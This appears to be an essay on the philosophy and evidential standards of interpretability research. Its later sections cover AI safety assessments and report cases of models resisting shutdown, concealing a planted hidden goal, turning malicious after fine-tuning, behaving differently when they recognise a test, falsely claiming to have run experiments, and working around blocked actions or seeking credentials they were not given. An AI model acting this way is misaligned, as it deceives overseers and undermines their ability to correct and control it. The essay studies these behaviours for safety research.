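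Pragmatic research has the opposite risk. A forum post called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the need for interpretability methods to compete with simpler methods that don't examine the model's internals. Work then survives if it beats those methods, whether or not it produces any understanding. Google DeepMind partly anticipates this by setting a different standard for projects that aim at understanding, in which researchers need only test a prediction that would be unlikely to come true if they were wrong.

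### Whether success on a proxy needs real structure

Joshi and colleagues object that the pragmatic approach relies on what it tries to avoid, because a method's success on a proxy task is a reason to expect success elsewhere only if the method has picked up something that is also present elsewhere. The punctuation latent that seemed to detect ChatGPT's writing was only a shortcut, and a researcher would have to rule out such shortcuts before trusting a method on other text. Google DeepMind gives a similar warning about a lie detector that works only when a model writes something like "I should lie now".

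A pragmatist can answer that varied tests rule out shortcuts without any theory of what is real. Suppose that a method is equally likely to have found real structure or a shortcut, that real structure always passes a proxy task, and that a shortcut passes half the time. If the method passes five tasks that would expose different shortcuts, the odds in favour of real structure are

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.5}\right)^5 = 32 \text{ to } 1$$

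If one shortcut is enough to pass all five tasks, the odds are only 2 to 1. The pragmatist needs some idea of how the tasks differ, but not a complete account of the network.

The pragmatist can also say that a method depends on something staying the same without knowing what that something is. Sailors relied on barometers long before meteorologists could explain storms. The realist has to make a similar assumption, because a correct account of one model may not hold for another, or even for the same model after more training. For example, Google DeepMind studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown priority, the model always complied. Researchers at Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's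 Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction. A detailed account of Gemini's internals might not have predicted this either.

These are good answers where researchers can sample the cases they care about. They are weaker for future models, which nobody can test yet, as Google DeepMind acknowledges when it calls its tasks proxies. Any prediction about those models depends on an assumption about what will carry over from current ones. Researchers who have identified the structure behind a method's success can at least say what to check in the new model and what would go wrong if it were missing, while those who know only that the method worked have to wait to find out whether it still does.

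### What each view would let a researcher say

The three views lead to different verdicts on some of the claims that interpretability researchers have made:

| Claim | Realist | Structuralist | Instrumentalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet has a direction that marks mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge | Accepts it | Accepts it if other equally good dictionaries contain the direction | Accepts it |
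| The bridge is one of the units in which Claude 3 Sonnet computes | Wants evidence that later layers use the direction at natural values | Wants evidence that rival ways of dividing the activations fail some test | Sees no need to decide |
| Mistral 7B arranges the weekdays in a circle | Accepts it | Accepts it, since the circle survives a change of axes | Accepts it where it helps predict the model's answers |
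| Pythia-70M uses 147 latents to choose between "is" and "are" | Accepts it for the set as a whole | Accepts that they carry the subject's number, but not that there are 147 units | Accepts it as a guide to what edits will do |
| Gemma 2 2B declines questions because its unknown-entity latent is active | Doubts it, because natural values have little effect | Doubts it for the same reason | Says only that strong steering makes the model decline |
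| The 26 heads are *the* indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small | Rejects it, because researchers have found rivals | Believes only in what the rivals share | Uses the circuit where its predictions hold |

Realists, structuralists and instrumentalists disagree most about whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature is a single unit. Suppose one dictionary has a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, another has separate latents for bridges and for San Francisco, and both correctly predict the effect of every edit tried so far. A realist thinks one dictionary may still be wrong, and looks for an edit on which their predictions differ. Until someone finds one, a structuralist believes only in the subspace the two dictionaries share. An instrumentalist uses whichever dictionary is more convenient, and has a reason to look for that edit only if some task depends on the answer.

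## Whether description, prediction and causation can be separated

An instrumentalist who uses whichever dictionary is more convenient assumes that researchers can predict a network's behavior without describing the network correctly. A realist who looks for an edit to distinguish two dictionaries assumes that causal experiments can correct a description. Whether these assumptions are reasonable depends on how far description, prediction and causation can be separated. The three could be separate in meaning, in evidence or in practice.

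Two claims are separate in meaning if one could be true and the other false. They are separate in evidence if a researcher could have good grounds for one and none for the other. They are separate in practice if someone could pursue one without working on the other. For example, a doctor can know that a certain rash usually comes before a fever without thinking that the rash causes the fever. These two claims differ in meaning, and watching patients may support only the claim about timing. But a doctor who has to choose a treatment also needs to know about causes.

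### Features that pass one test and fail another

The three achievements come apart in real models, as experiments by Che and Li show:

| Feature | Does it predict? | Does editing it change behaviour? | Share of the behaviour lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | Yes (AUROC 0.874) | Not at natural values (accuracy changes by −0.2 points) | 0.20 |
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | Yes (AUROC 0.745) | Yes, at extreme values (abstention rises from 33% to 79%) | 0.07 |
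| 147 agreement latents, Pythia-70M | Yes, since their values differ between singular and plural subjects | Yes, at natural values | 0.95 |

The known-entity latent predicts behaviour without controlling it, at least at natural values. Copying its value between prompts that use different names for the same thing left accuracy almost unchanged. The latent does control behaviour when researchers change its value enough. Ferrando and colleagues used it to make Gemma invent facts about a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

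Only the agreement latents pass every test. Changing the unknown-entity latent changes the model's behaviour, but there is little evidence that the model itself uses this latent. The margins of error are wide, however, so the model may make some use of either entity latent.

A feature can also be a cause without being a predictor. Suppose a network's output is *a* − *b*, and an earlier layer always sets *b* equal to *a*. The output is always zero, so knowing *a* doesn't help predict it. But setting *a* to zero while leaving *b* alone changes the output to −*b*. Prediction can also succeed when the description is wrong, as it did with the punctuation latent that seemed to detect ChatGPT's writing.

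These cases show that, for simple claims, "this feature predicts the behaviour" and "this feature causes the behaviour" mean different things, since either can be true without the other. They also show that evidence for one can be poor evidence for the other.

### When a wrong model predicts better

Prediction and causation can diverge even when a researcher knows which variables are causes. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows that a true causal model, estimated from limited data, can predict worse than a false one. The expected squared error on a new case has three parts:

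$$\text{error} = \text{Var}(Y) + \text{bias}^2 + \text{Var}(\hat f)$$

Prediction error combines noise that no model can remove, bias from giving the model the wrong form, and variance from estimating it on a limited sample. Someone who wants to explain tries to remove the bias, while someone who wants to predict cares only about the total error and may accept some bias to reduce variance.

Suppose that two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both affect how strongly a language model tends to refuse:

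$$y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \varepsilon$$

Here ε stands for the effect of other details of the prompt and has variance σ². A regression that leaves out $x_2$ is false, but it predicts better on average if

$$\sigma^2 > \beta_2^2\, S$$

where *S* is the total squared variation in $x_2$ that $x_1$ doesn't account for. Take σ² = 1 and $\beta_2$ = 0.3, and let each prompt add 0.25 to *S*. With 25 prompts, the right-hand side is about 0.56, so the false model wins. With 100 prompts it is 2.25, and the true model wins.

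A team with few labelled prompts might therefore predict refusals better from $x_1$ alone, but it shouldn't conclude that $x_2$ has no effect. The false model loses this advantage as the team collects more data, but a probe that exploits correlations between features can keep its advantage with any amount of data.

Shmueli's examples come mainly from fields such as economics and information systems, where researchers fit regressions to observational data and use theory to decide what causes what. Interpretability researchers can intervene on a network, so they have less reason to treat a good fit as an explanation. Shmueli also cites a wrong theory that made useful predictions, Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, which navigators kept using long after astronomers had rejected it.

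### Whether "represents" already means "is used"

One possible objection to separating the three is that these cases rely on descriptions that claim unusually little. "This latent is more active on known entities" doesn't describe what the model does with the latent. But researchers usually say that a latent *represents* something, which may already be a claim about how the model uses it.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, review how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers apply the word, and find three levels:

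- **Information.** A state represents anything it carries information about. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.
- **Usable information.** The information must also matter for the system's goals or be in a form that later parts could read. The signals leaving the eye contain the identity of an object, but the brain has to process them much further before a simple decoder could read it.
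- **Used information.** The state must actually affect later processing or behaviour.

A linear probe gives evidence about which information a system could use, and interventions give evidence about which information it does use. Baker and colleagues say that evidence at the usable level supports accounts of how a system could do something, while evidence at the used level supports accounts of how it actually does it. They don't rank the levels, because each suits different research. In a small, informal poll, they asked visitors to a conference poster which level they thought at and which they published at. Nobody reported a higher level for their publications than for their thinking, which suggests that some researchers have a stronger notion of representation in mind than their published work tests.

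Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for a network's activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. A successful probe is enough to satisfy the first condition.

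To test whether a model uses a property, researchers edit its activations so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before. To count as using the property, the model must then do worse in a way that fits it. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". Removing information about grammatical number should move both towards 50%. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it still has the number right, and the edit has damaged something else.

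Testing for misrepresentation requires a different edit. Harding imagines that BERT, an early Google language model, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If it does so because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, then editing its activations so that probes classify the word as a noun should make BERT accept the sentence.

The condition matters because information alone can't explain how a representation could be wrong. If some brain cells respond both to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces, they carry reliable information about "faces or face-like sockets" and are never wrong about that. To say that they mistake a socket for a face, we have to assume something about what the response is for or how the rest of the brain treats it. If carrying information were enough for representation, a state would also represent too many things. *Representation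 in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A traveller navigates by the streets on the map and not by facts about ink, which is a reason to say that the map represents only the streets.

On a demanding notion of representation, "this latent represents known entities" includes a causal claim. But description can still be separated from causation. When we call a red patch of skin sunburn, we say what caused it, but we can also describe the patch without naming a cause. Similarly, a researcher can report that a latent carries usable information and leave open whether the model uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word they spelled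 from the ripples, but that doesn't mean the pond represents the word.

Philosophers also disagree about whether representation requires use. Harding calls the three conditions building blocks, not a definition. Yetman's conditions also include a causal role, but Yetman claims only that they are jointly sufficient. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the misrepresentation condition redundant for its own purposes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that explains representation as carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. On that view, a probe is direct evidence of representation.

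Knowing how a system uses a representation also doesn't always settle what it represents. Biologists have known for decades that cells in a frog's brain respond to small, dark, moving spots and help the frog catch prey. But as Baker and colleagues note, researchers still argue about whether these cells represent "frog food" or "small moving objects".

### What prediction on new inputs takes for granted

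Another argument against separation is that predicting behaviour in a new setting means assuming that something stays the same, and the reasons for assuming this are usually causal. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) study the closely related problem of when researchers can apply a causal effect measured in one population to another where they can't run experiments. They call this problem transportability.

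They imagine a trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can reweight the results:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

Here *x* is the treatment, *y* is the outcome, *z* is a person's age group, and the star marks quantities for New York. Suppose that in both cities the treatment raises the recovery rate by 30 percentage points for people under 50 and by 10 points for everyone else. The average effect is then 24 points in Los Angeles if 70% of people there are under 50, and 18 points in New York if 40% are.

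Suppose that nobody recorded age, but researchers know that language skill differs between the cities and that it depends on age without affecting recovery. If skill differs because the cities' ages differ, the researchers have to adjust the effect. But if both cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers learn language earlier, the effect is 24 points in both places. The recorded data could look the same in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is "a causal, not statistical notion".

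The same difficulty can arise when no one intervenes. The probe for dangerous requests raises 1,094 alarms in every 100,000 requests, of which 95 are right. Suppose it raises twice as many in a new country. If people there send more dangerous requests and the probe's error rates haven't changed, about 55% of its alarms are right. If the number of dangerous requests is the same but local slang sets off the probe, only about 4% are right. The number of alarms doesn't distinguish these cases, so the team has to know what caused the increase.

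This is a good argument about evidence, but it has two limits. First, the team needs the causal assumption only if it has not checked, or cannot check, a random sample of alarms from the new country. Second, the assumption concerns how requests affect the probe's reading, not how that reading affects the model. In the imaginary network B, no part of the network uses the direction that predicts refusal, but a probe on that direction would work in any setting where the early detector still switched it on.

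Even so, knowing that a model uses a direction may be a reason to expect a probe on it to keep working after further training. If later layers depend on the direction, a change to it during that training will tend to change the model's behaviour, and training may correct the change. A change to an unused direction wouldn't affect behaviour, so it wouldn't be corrected in this way. Joshi and colleagues give this kind of generalisation as their main reason for wanting causal methods in interpretability.

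### What an edit to a feature changes

Causal claims may depend on descriptions as well. Millière and Buckner adopt the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y* while every other variable stays fixed. Researchers who apply this account have to say what the other variables are.

Suppose a network's output is *a* + *b*. If researchers describe its state by *a* and *b*, raising *a* by 1 with *b* fixed raises the output by 1, so *a* is a cause. But they could also describe the state by *a* and the total *s* = *a* + *b*. Raising *a* by 1 with *s* fixed means lowering *b* by 1, and the output doesn't change. Whether *a* is a cause therefore depends on which description they use, even though both describe the network completely.

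Real features raise the same problem. In Harding's example, a model must complete "The man with the children … at us" with "waves" and not "wave". An edit meant to remove information about which nouns are singular might also scramble the model's information about how the words fit together. The model would then make errors that look like evidence that it uses grammatical number. Harding proposes checking probes for the other properties, but researchers can check only the properties they have thought of. The result also depends on how they write a value into the model, as it did for the agreement latents.

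However, a causal claim about an exact edit doesn't need an agreed list of features. In the example, the two edits add (1, 0) and (1, −1) to the pair (*a*, *b*). Researchers who prefer different descriptions will agree that the first edit raises the output by 1 and the second doesn't change it. They disagree only about which edit to call "changing *a*". The argument therefore applies to claims such as "removing the honesty feature changes the answer", whose meaning depends on how the features are described, but not to "adding this vector at layer 12 changes the answer", which needs only a description of the edit.

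### Separation in practice

An engineer with a single task can often ignore one or more of description, prediction and causation. Baker and colleagues give the example of a device that reads a person's intended movements from brain activity to control a robotic arm. Its designers need a signal they can decode, whether or not the brain is currently using that signal. But experiments on rhesus macaques suggest that animals can control such a device mainly with patterns of activity that are already well established, presumably because the brain uses them. Here too, knowing which patterns the brain uses helped to show which predictor would work.

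Research aimed at understanding combines description, prediction and causation more thoroughly. To test the entity latents, Che and Li needed labels for known and unknown entities, latents that distinguished the two, and measurements of the latents' natural range. Without this descriptive and predictive work, they would have had no natural values to set the latents to.

Prediction can also expose gaps in an explanation. Shmueli treats predictive accuracy and explanatory power as separate dimensions of every model, and suggests description as a third. A purely predictive model can serve as a benchmark for an explanatory one. If a probe on all of a layer's activations correctly predicted 95% of a model's refusals and a proposed mechanism predicted only 70%, the mechanism would probably be leaving out something important. If the two scores were close, there might be little left to find, at least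 for predicting refusals on similar prompts.

Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by whether it matches one true division. The best division for controlling a model might then differ from the best one for detecting deception. Researchers who accept this can still report separate scores for description, prediction and causation, but they can't call a description good without looking at the other two.

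### What an instrumentalist can say about causes

An instrumentalist can accept many causal claims without treating features as real parts of a network. "Steering with this latent makes the model abstain more often" is a claim about how to control the model, and anyone can check it by comparing outputs with and without steering. "This latent is how the model decides to abstain" is a stronger claim, because it is about the model's unedited runs and implies that the latent's natural values determine whether it abstains in them.

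The instrumentalist can partly account for the stronger claim, because installation, removal and rescue are also edits with measurable results. "The model uses this feature" could be shorthand for a long list of such results, including those of edits nobody has tried. If an account correctly predicted the result of every possible edit, a realist could add very little to it. The two might still disagree about whether *a* and *b* or *a* and *s* were the real variables, but the answer would not change the result of any experiment on that network.

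Baker and colleagues take a similar view of the debate about whether representations really exist. They think it is worth asking whether a brain or network has the structure that a particular theory attributes to it. But they see little point in asking which notion of representation is the real one, since researchers have many legitimate ones.

Nobody can test every edit to a layer with thousands of dimensions, so a claim about how a model does something always goes beyond the results that support it. For example, installing the direction for unknown entities in Llama 3.1 8B is nearly enough to produce abstention, but removing it changes little. An instrumentalist can record both results and use the direction to make the model abstain, but not to stop it abstaining. Someone who wants to say how the model does it has to explain why the results differ, and each explanation predicts the outcome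 of an experiment that those two results don't settle. If other signals can also trigger abstention, removing all of them together should have a much larger effect than removing any one. If later layers compensate for the edit, holding those layers at their original values should reveal the effect of removing the direction.

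## What internal evidence supports in safety assessments of AI models

Before releasing a model, developers usually test it and publish the results in a document called a system card. Some of these results now come from studying the model's internals. A developer might use an internal finding to start an investigation, run a monitor, edit the model or argue that it is safe to release. A finding that is good enough for one of these uses may not be good enough for another.

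### Searching for a planted goal

A method for finding hidden goals is hard to test on an ordinary model, because nobody knows whether the model has any. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted a goal in a model and had teams look for it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe that model and repeat the search with AI agents as the auditors.

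The model is a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training data included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, networks that score another model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor succeeds by discovering that the model's odd habits exploit what it has learned about reward models.

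Some of the agents could use a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. The first writes a description $V(h)$ of an activation vector $h$, and the second, $R$, tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_h\left[\|h - R(V(h))\|^2\right]$$

As with a sparse autoencoder, the loss measures only reconstruction, so a description can be false and still score well.

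Agents with the natural language autoencoder found the answer even when they couldn't search the model's training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't reliably help. Agents using it found latents for particular biases, such as the one about chocolate, but not for the idea of reward-model bias. The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer to read, which most auditors wouldn't. When they trained the natural language autoencoder on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

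Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count a win as identifying the "root cause" of the model's behaviour, which is a causal claim. But their grading rule requires only that an agent's report establish that the model has the relevant knowledge, for example by naming the Oxford study. Descriptions of activations can be evidence of such knowledge. To show that the knowledge leads the model to put chocolate in recipes, an auditor would also have to disrupt that knowledge and check whether the model stops adding chocolate. The researchers could reasonably skip this step because they knew how Marks and colleagues had trained the model, but someone auditing an ordinary model would need to do it.

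### Persona features

OpenAI researchers used internal evidence to explain emergent misalignment, a behaviour they could already see. After fine-tuning on insecure code, or on bad advice about one subject, GPT-4o starts giving malicious answers about other subjects. One version, trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance, suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared the model's activations before and after such fine-tuning:

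1. They ran both versions on 44 test prompts and measured how much the average activation of each of an autoencoder's 2.1 million latents had changed.
2. They took 1,000 latents that had increased and steered the model with each one.
3. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment and labelled them by reading the passages on which they fired.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that the feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, a "toxic persona" latent, activates on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned versions. These results are enough to support the title's claim that the features control the behaviour.

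The latent's increase also separated all the misaligned versions from all the aligned ones, though this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers had ranked latents by how much they rose in some of the same misaligned models. The latent also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which is stronger evidence. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive according to other tests.

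The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned various personas from its original training text and that fine-tuning on bad answers amplifies the malicious ones. They call this explanation plausible, which seems right. They steered the model as strongly as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less, so the experiment doesn't show that the rise in the latent's activation that fine-tuning produces is enough to cause the behaviour.

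Later work has strengthened the case. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models close to their original rates. A feature found by examining a misaligned model might only describe the result of the fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this concern by identifying the relevant subspace before any misaligned model exists and comparing interventions on it with interventions on random subspaces.

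Wang and colleagues also propose using such latents as an early warning. The toxic persona latent rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, whereas misalignment appeared on the test prompts only when the share was somewhere between 25% and 75%. But the models trained on 5% bad data still scored 0% for misalignment, which appeared only in separate models trained on more bad data. The latent therefore detected the bad data, but nobody knows whether the models trained on 5% were misaligned. Such a rise would justify inspecting the data but not rejecting the model.

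### Signs that a model recognises a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will be too reassuring. Asking the model whether it suspects a test is unreliable because, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, the question itself suggests one. A model can also act on its suspicion without mentioning it. *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes models trained to use a certain Python notation more often in test-like settings. When the researchers removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, it still used the notation 7 percentage points more often in those settings. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points.

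In one set of evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test about 13% of the time. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for concepts such as fake or suspicious content had grown stronger during training. When researchers suppressed such features to reduce the model's awareness of being tested, it mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, but still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

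Anthropic drew two conclusions from the suppression experiments. The first was that the model's recognition of tests influenced some of its behaviour. This is a causal claim, and it depends on the edit having removed recognition and nothing else. The second was that Anthropic couldn't rule out test awareness as a partial explanation for the model's low rates of deception. This conclusion needs much less evidence, and it was reason enough to trust the test results less.

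Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured unspoken awareness of being tested in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the model as aware if any description mentioned a test. By this measure, it was aware in 4% of ordinary coding sessions and in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model itself never mentioned a test. The rate rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Making prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

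These checks support comparisons between evaluations, but the percentages mean little on their own. Mistakes accumulate over many descriptions. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 4.9% of transcripts would wrongly count as aware with 50 tokens, and 39% with 500. The measure can also miss awareness: on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it found less awareness than the model had openly expressed.

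Even a reliable measure of a model's awareness that it is being tested wouldn't show how much that awareness changes its behaviour. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a search for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. An AI investigator using a natural language autoencoder found cases in which the model apparently recognised a test without mentioning it, or took an action while internally representing it as wrong. Anthropic judged that none of these patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern.

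The search supports that judgement only if it could have found serious misalignment had there been any. The investigator read transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. Its findings are good evidence that these patterns occur but poor evidence of how common they are. They also provide little evidence about problems the other monitoring missed or about the version Anthropic released.

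### When finding nothing is reassuring

A suspicious feature gives researchers something to test. The absence of one is reassuring only if the search would probably have found it. Suppose that a fraction *p* of models have a hidden goal, that a method finds such a goal with probability *s*, and that it reports one by mistake with probability *f*. If the method finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden goal is

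$$\Pr(\text{goal} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

With *p* at 10% and *f* at 2%, two methods compare as follows:

| Share of hidden goals the method finds | Chance of a goal if it reports one | Chance of a goal if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 1% |
| 20% | 53% | 8% |

The weaker method is worth running because a positive result raises the chance that the model has a hidden goal from 10% to 53%, but a negative result lowers it only to 8%. In the planted-goal experiment, an auditor who relied on the sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text, or who read the wrong layer, could have reported finding nothing suspicious in a model that had a hidden goal.

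Developers can estimate *s* by planting goals in many models and counting how many the method finds. Even if it finds every one, they need 29 models to be 95% confident that it misses no more than 10%, by the same arithmetic as for a monitor's false alarms. That estimate covers only goals like the planted ones. A goal that arises by accident may have no documents describing it, and some information may be impossible for a language model to put into words, such as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' example of a hidden trigger that a model responds to but can't describe.

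Searches are also easier when researchers already know what they are looking for. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly straightforward, because the misbehaviour was known, easy to reproduce and caused by a brief round of fine-tuning. They found that the main persona latents were among the 100 whose activation rose most on the fine-tuning data alone, so a researcher without the test prompts might still have noticed them. But they needed prompts that brought out the misbehaviour to measure what the latents did.

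The same caution applies to behavioural tests. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The card adds that readers should consider the results alongside what it reports about test awareness and the limits of monitoring.

### What the label "deception" adds

A latent that fires on text about deception may mark only the topic, and would fire just as well on a detective novel. Williams and colleagues explain that philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to form a false belief, and lying as asserting something one doesn't believe. A model that makes a false statement in a joke, a story or an honest mistake is therefore neither lying nor deceiving. Each stronger description of the latent needs more evidence:

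| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The latent marks the topic of deception | It fires on passages about deception and not on similar passages about something else |
| It marks the model's own false assertions | It fires on these but not when the model writes fiction or reports someone else's lie |
| It marks lies | The model also represents the true answer, and uses it in other tasks |
| It marks deception | The model's choice of what to say depends on whether the listener will be misled |

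Researchers could test the last claim by telling the model that the listener already knows the truth. If the model made the false statement to mislead the listener, it should then be less likely to repeat it.

Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs and intentions, and Williams and colleagues discuss two responses. One is to count any output that predictably misleads people as deception. Researchers could then establish deception from behaviour alone, and finding a deception feature would add little evidence. The other is to look for internal states that work like beliefs and intentions, perhaps to varying degrees.

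An example from the Anthropic card for Mythos 5.1 shows how much current internal evidence can support. An early version of the model wrote that one strategy for a game had won decisively "in my runs", although it had no means of running code. The transcript alone establishes that the claim was false. Descriptions of the model's activations said that it had never run the experiment, which is some evidence that it was lying rather than confused. But such descriptions often contain false details. Researchers have studied how accurate they are about the text a model is reading, which can be checked, but not about what the model believes.

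Words such as "aware" need the same care. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 states that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it does something reckless. According to the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, features related to evasion and policy violations fired when that model tried to work around a blocked action. Anthropic concluded that these features tracked the model getting around a check, rather than a belief that doing so was wrong. Other evidence suggested that the model treated its workaround as legitimate.

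### Matching the evidence to the decision

| Decision | What the developer has to show | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start an investigation | That the finding is worth someone's time | A suggestive result, even from an unreliable tool |
| Run a monitor | That alarms accompany the behaviour often enough | Error rates on representative traffic, rechecked when the model changes |
| Edit the model | That the edit reduces harm without doing comparable damage | Tests of the edited model, including on tasks the edit wasn't meant to affect |
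| Declare the model safe | That serious misbehaviour is unlikely wherever people will use it | Searches with known detection rates on the released model, together with evidence from its behaviour |

An investigation can begin with weak evidence because researchers will check it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of its activations, which suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led them to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response, so the evidence for faulty data no longer depended on how reliable the descriptions were.

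To rely on a monitor, developers need to know its error rates, but not how the model uses the information the monitor detects. While training Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ran probes for dishonesty, cheating and test awareness on every transcript during most of the later stages. People reviewed the most worrying cases, which sometimes led Anthropic to fix problems in the training. Anthropic never trained the model directly on the probes' scores. Doing so could have lowered the scores by changing the model's activations without changing its behaviour, making the probes less useful.

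A developer has to know what an edit to a model will do before making it, and a feature's label can be misleading about the effect. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a feature for unsafe and risky code that was active while the model searched for credentials it hadn't been given. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching, but amplifying it did too, because the model then often refused the task as unsafe. A developer who removed the feature because of its label might also remove a source of caution.

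Some circuits that lead a model to withhold information are worth keeping. Williams and colleagues imagine one circuit that makes a model hide dangerous abilities from regulators, another that makes it withhold public figures' home addresses, and a third that makes it withhold a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and direct them to emergency care. Only the first is an obvious candidate for removal, and no measurement of the circuits could establish that without a judgement about who is entitled to the information.

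The case for releasing a model still depends heavily on evidence about its behaviour. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" for Mythos 5.1 because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not anything found in the model's activations. It again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that interpretability was one of several sources of evidence, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

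Anthropic argues for the safety of each model by describing what has changed since its previous assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, worries that this could let Anthropic keep relying on an old argument after it has stopped being credible, because each change looks too small to matter. Internal evidence carries the same risk. If a search finds 90% of planted goals in one model and slightly fewer in each successor, a developer who keeps citing the original figure will become increasingly overconfident that a model has no hidden goals when the search finds none.
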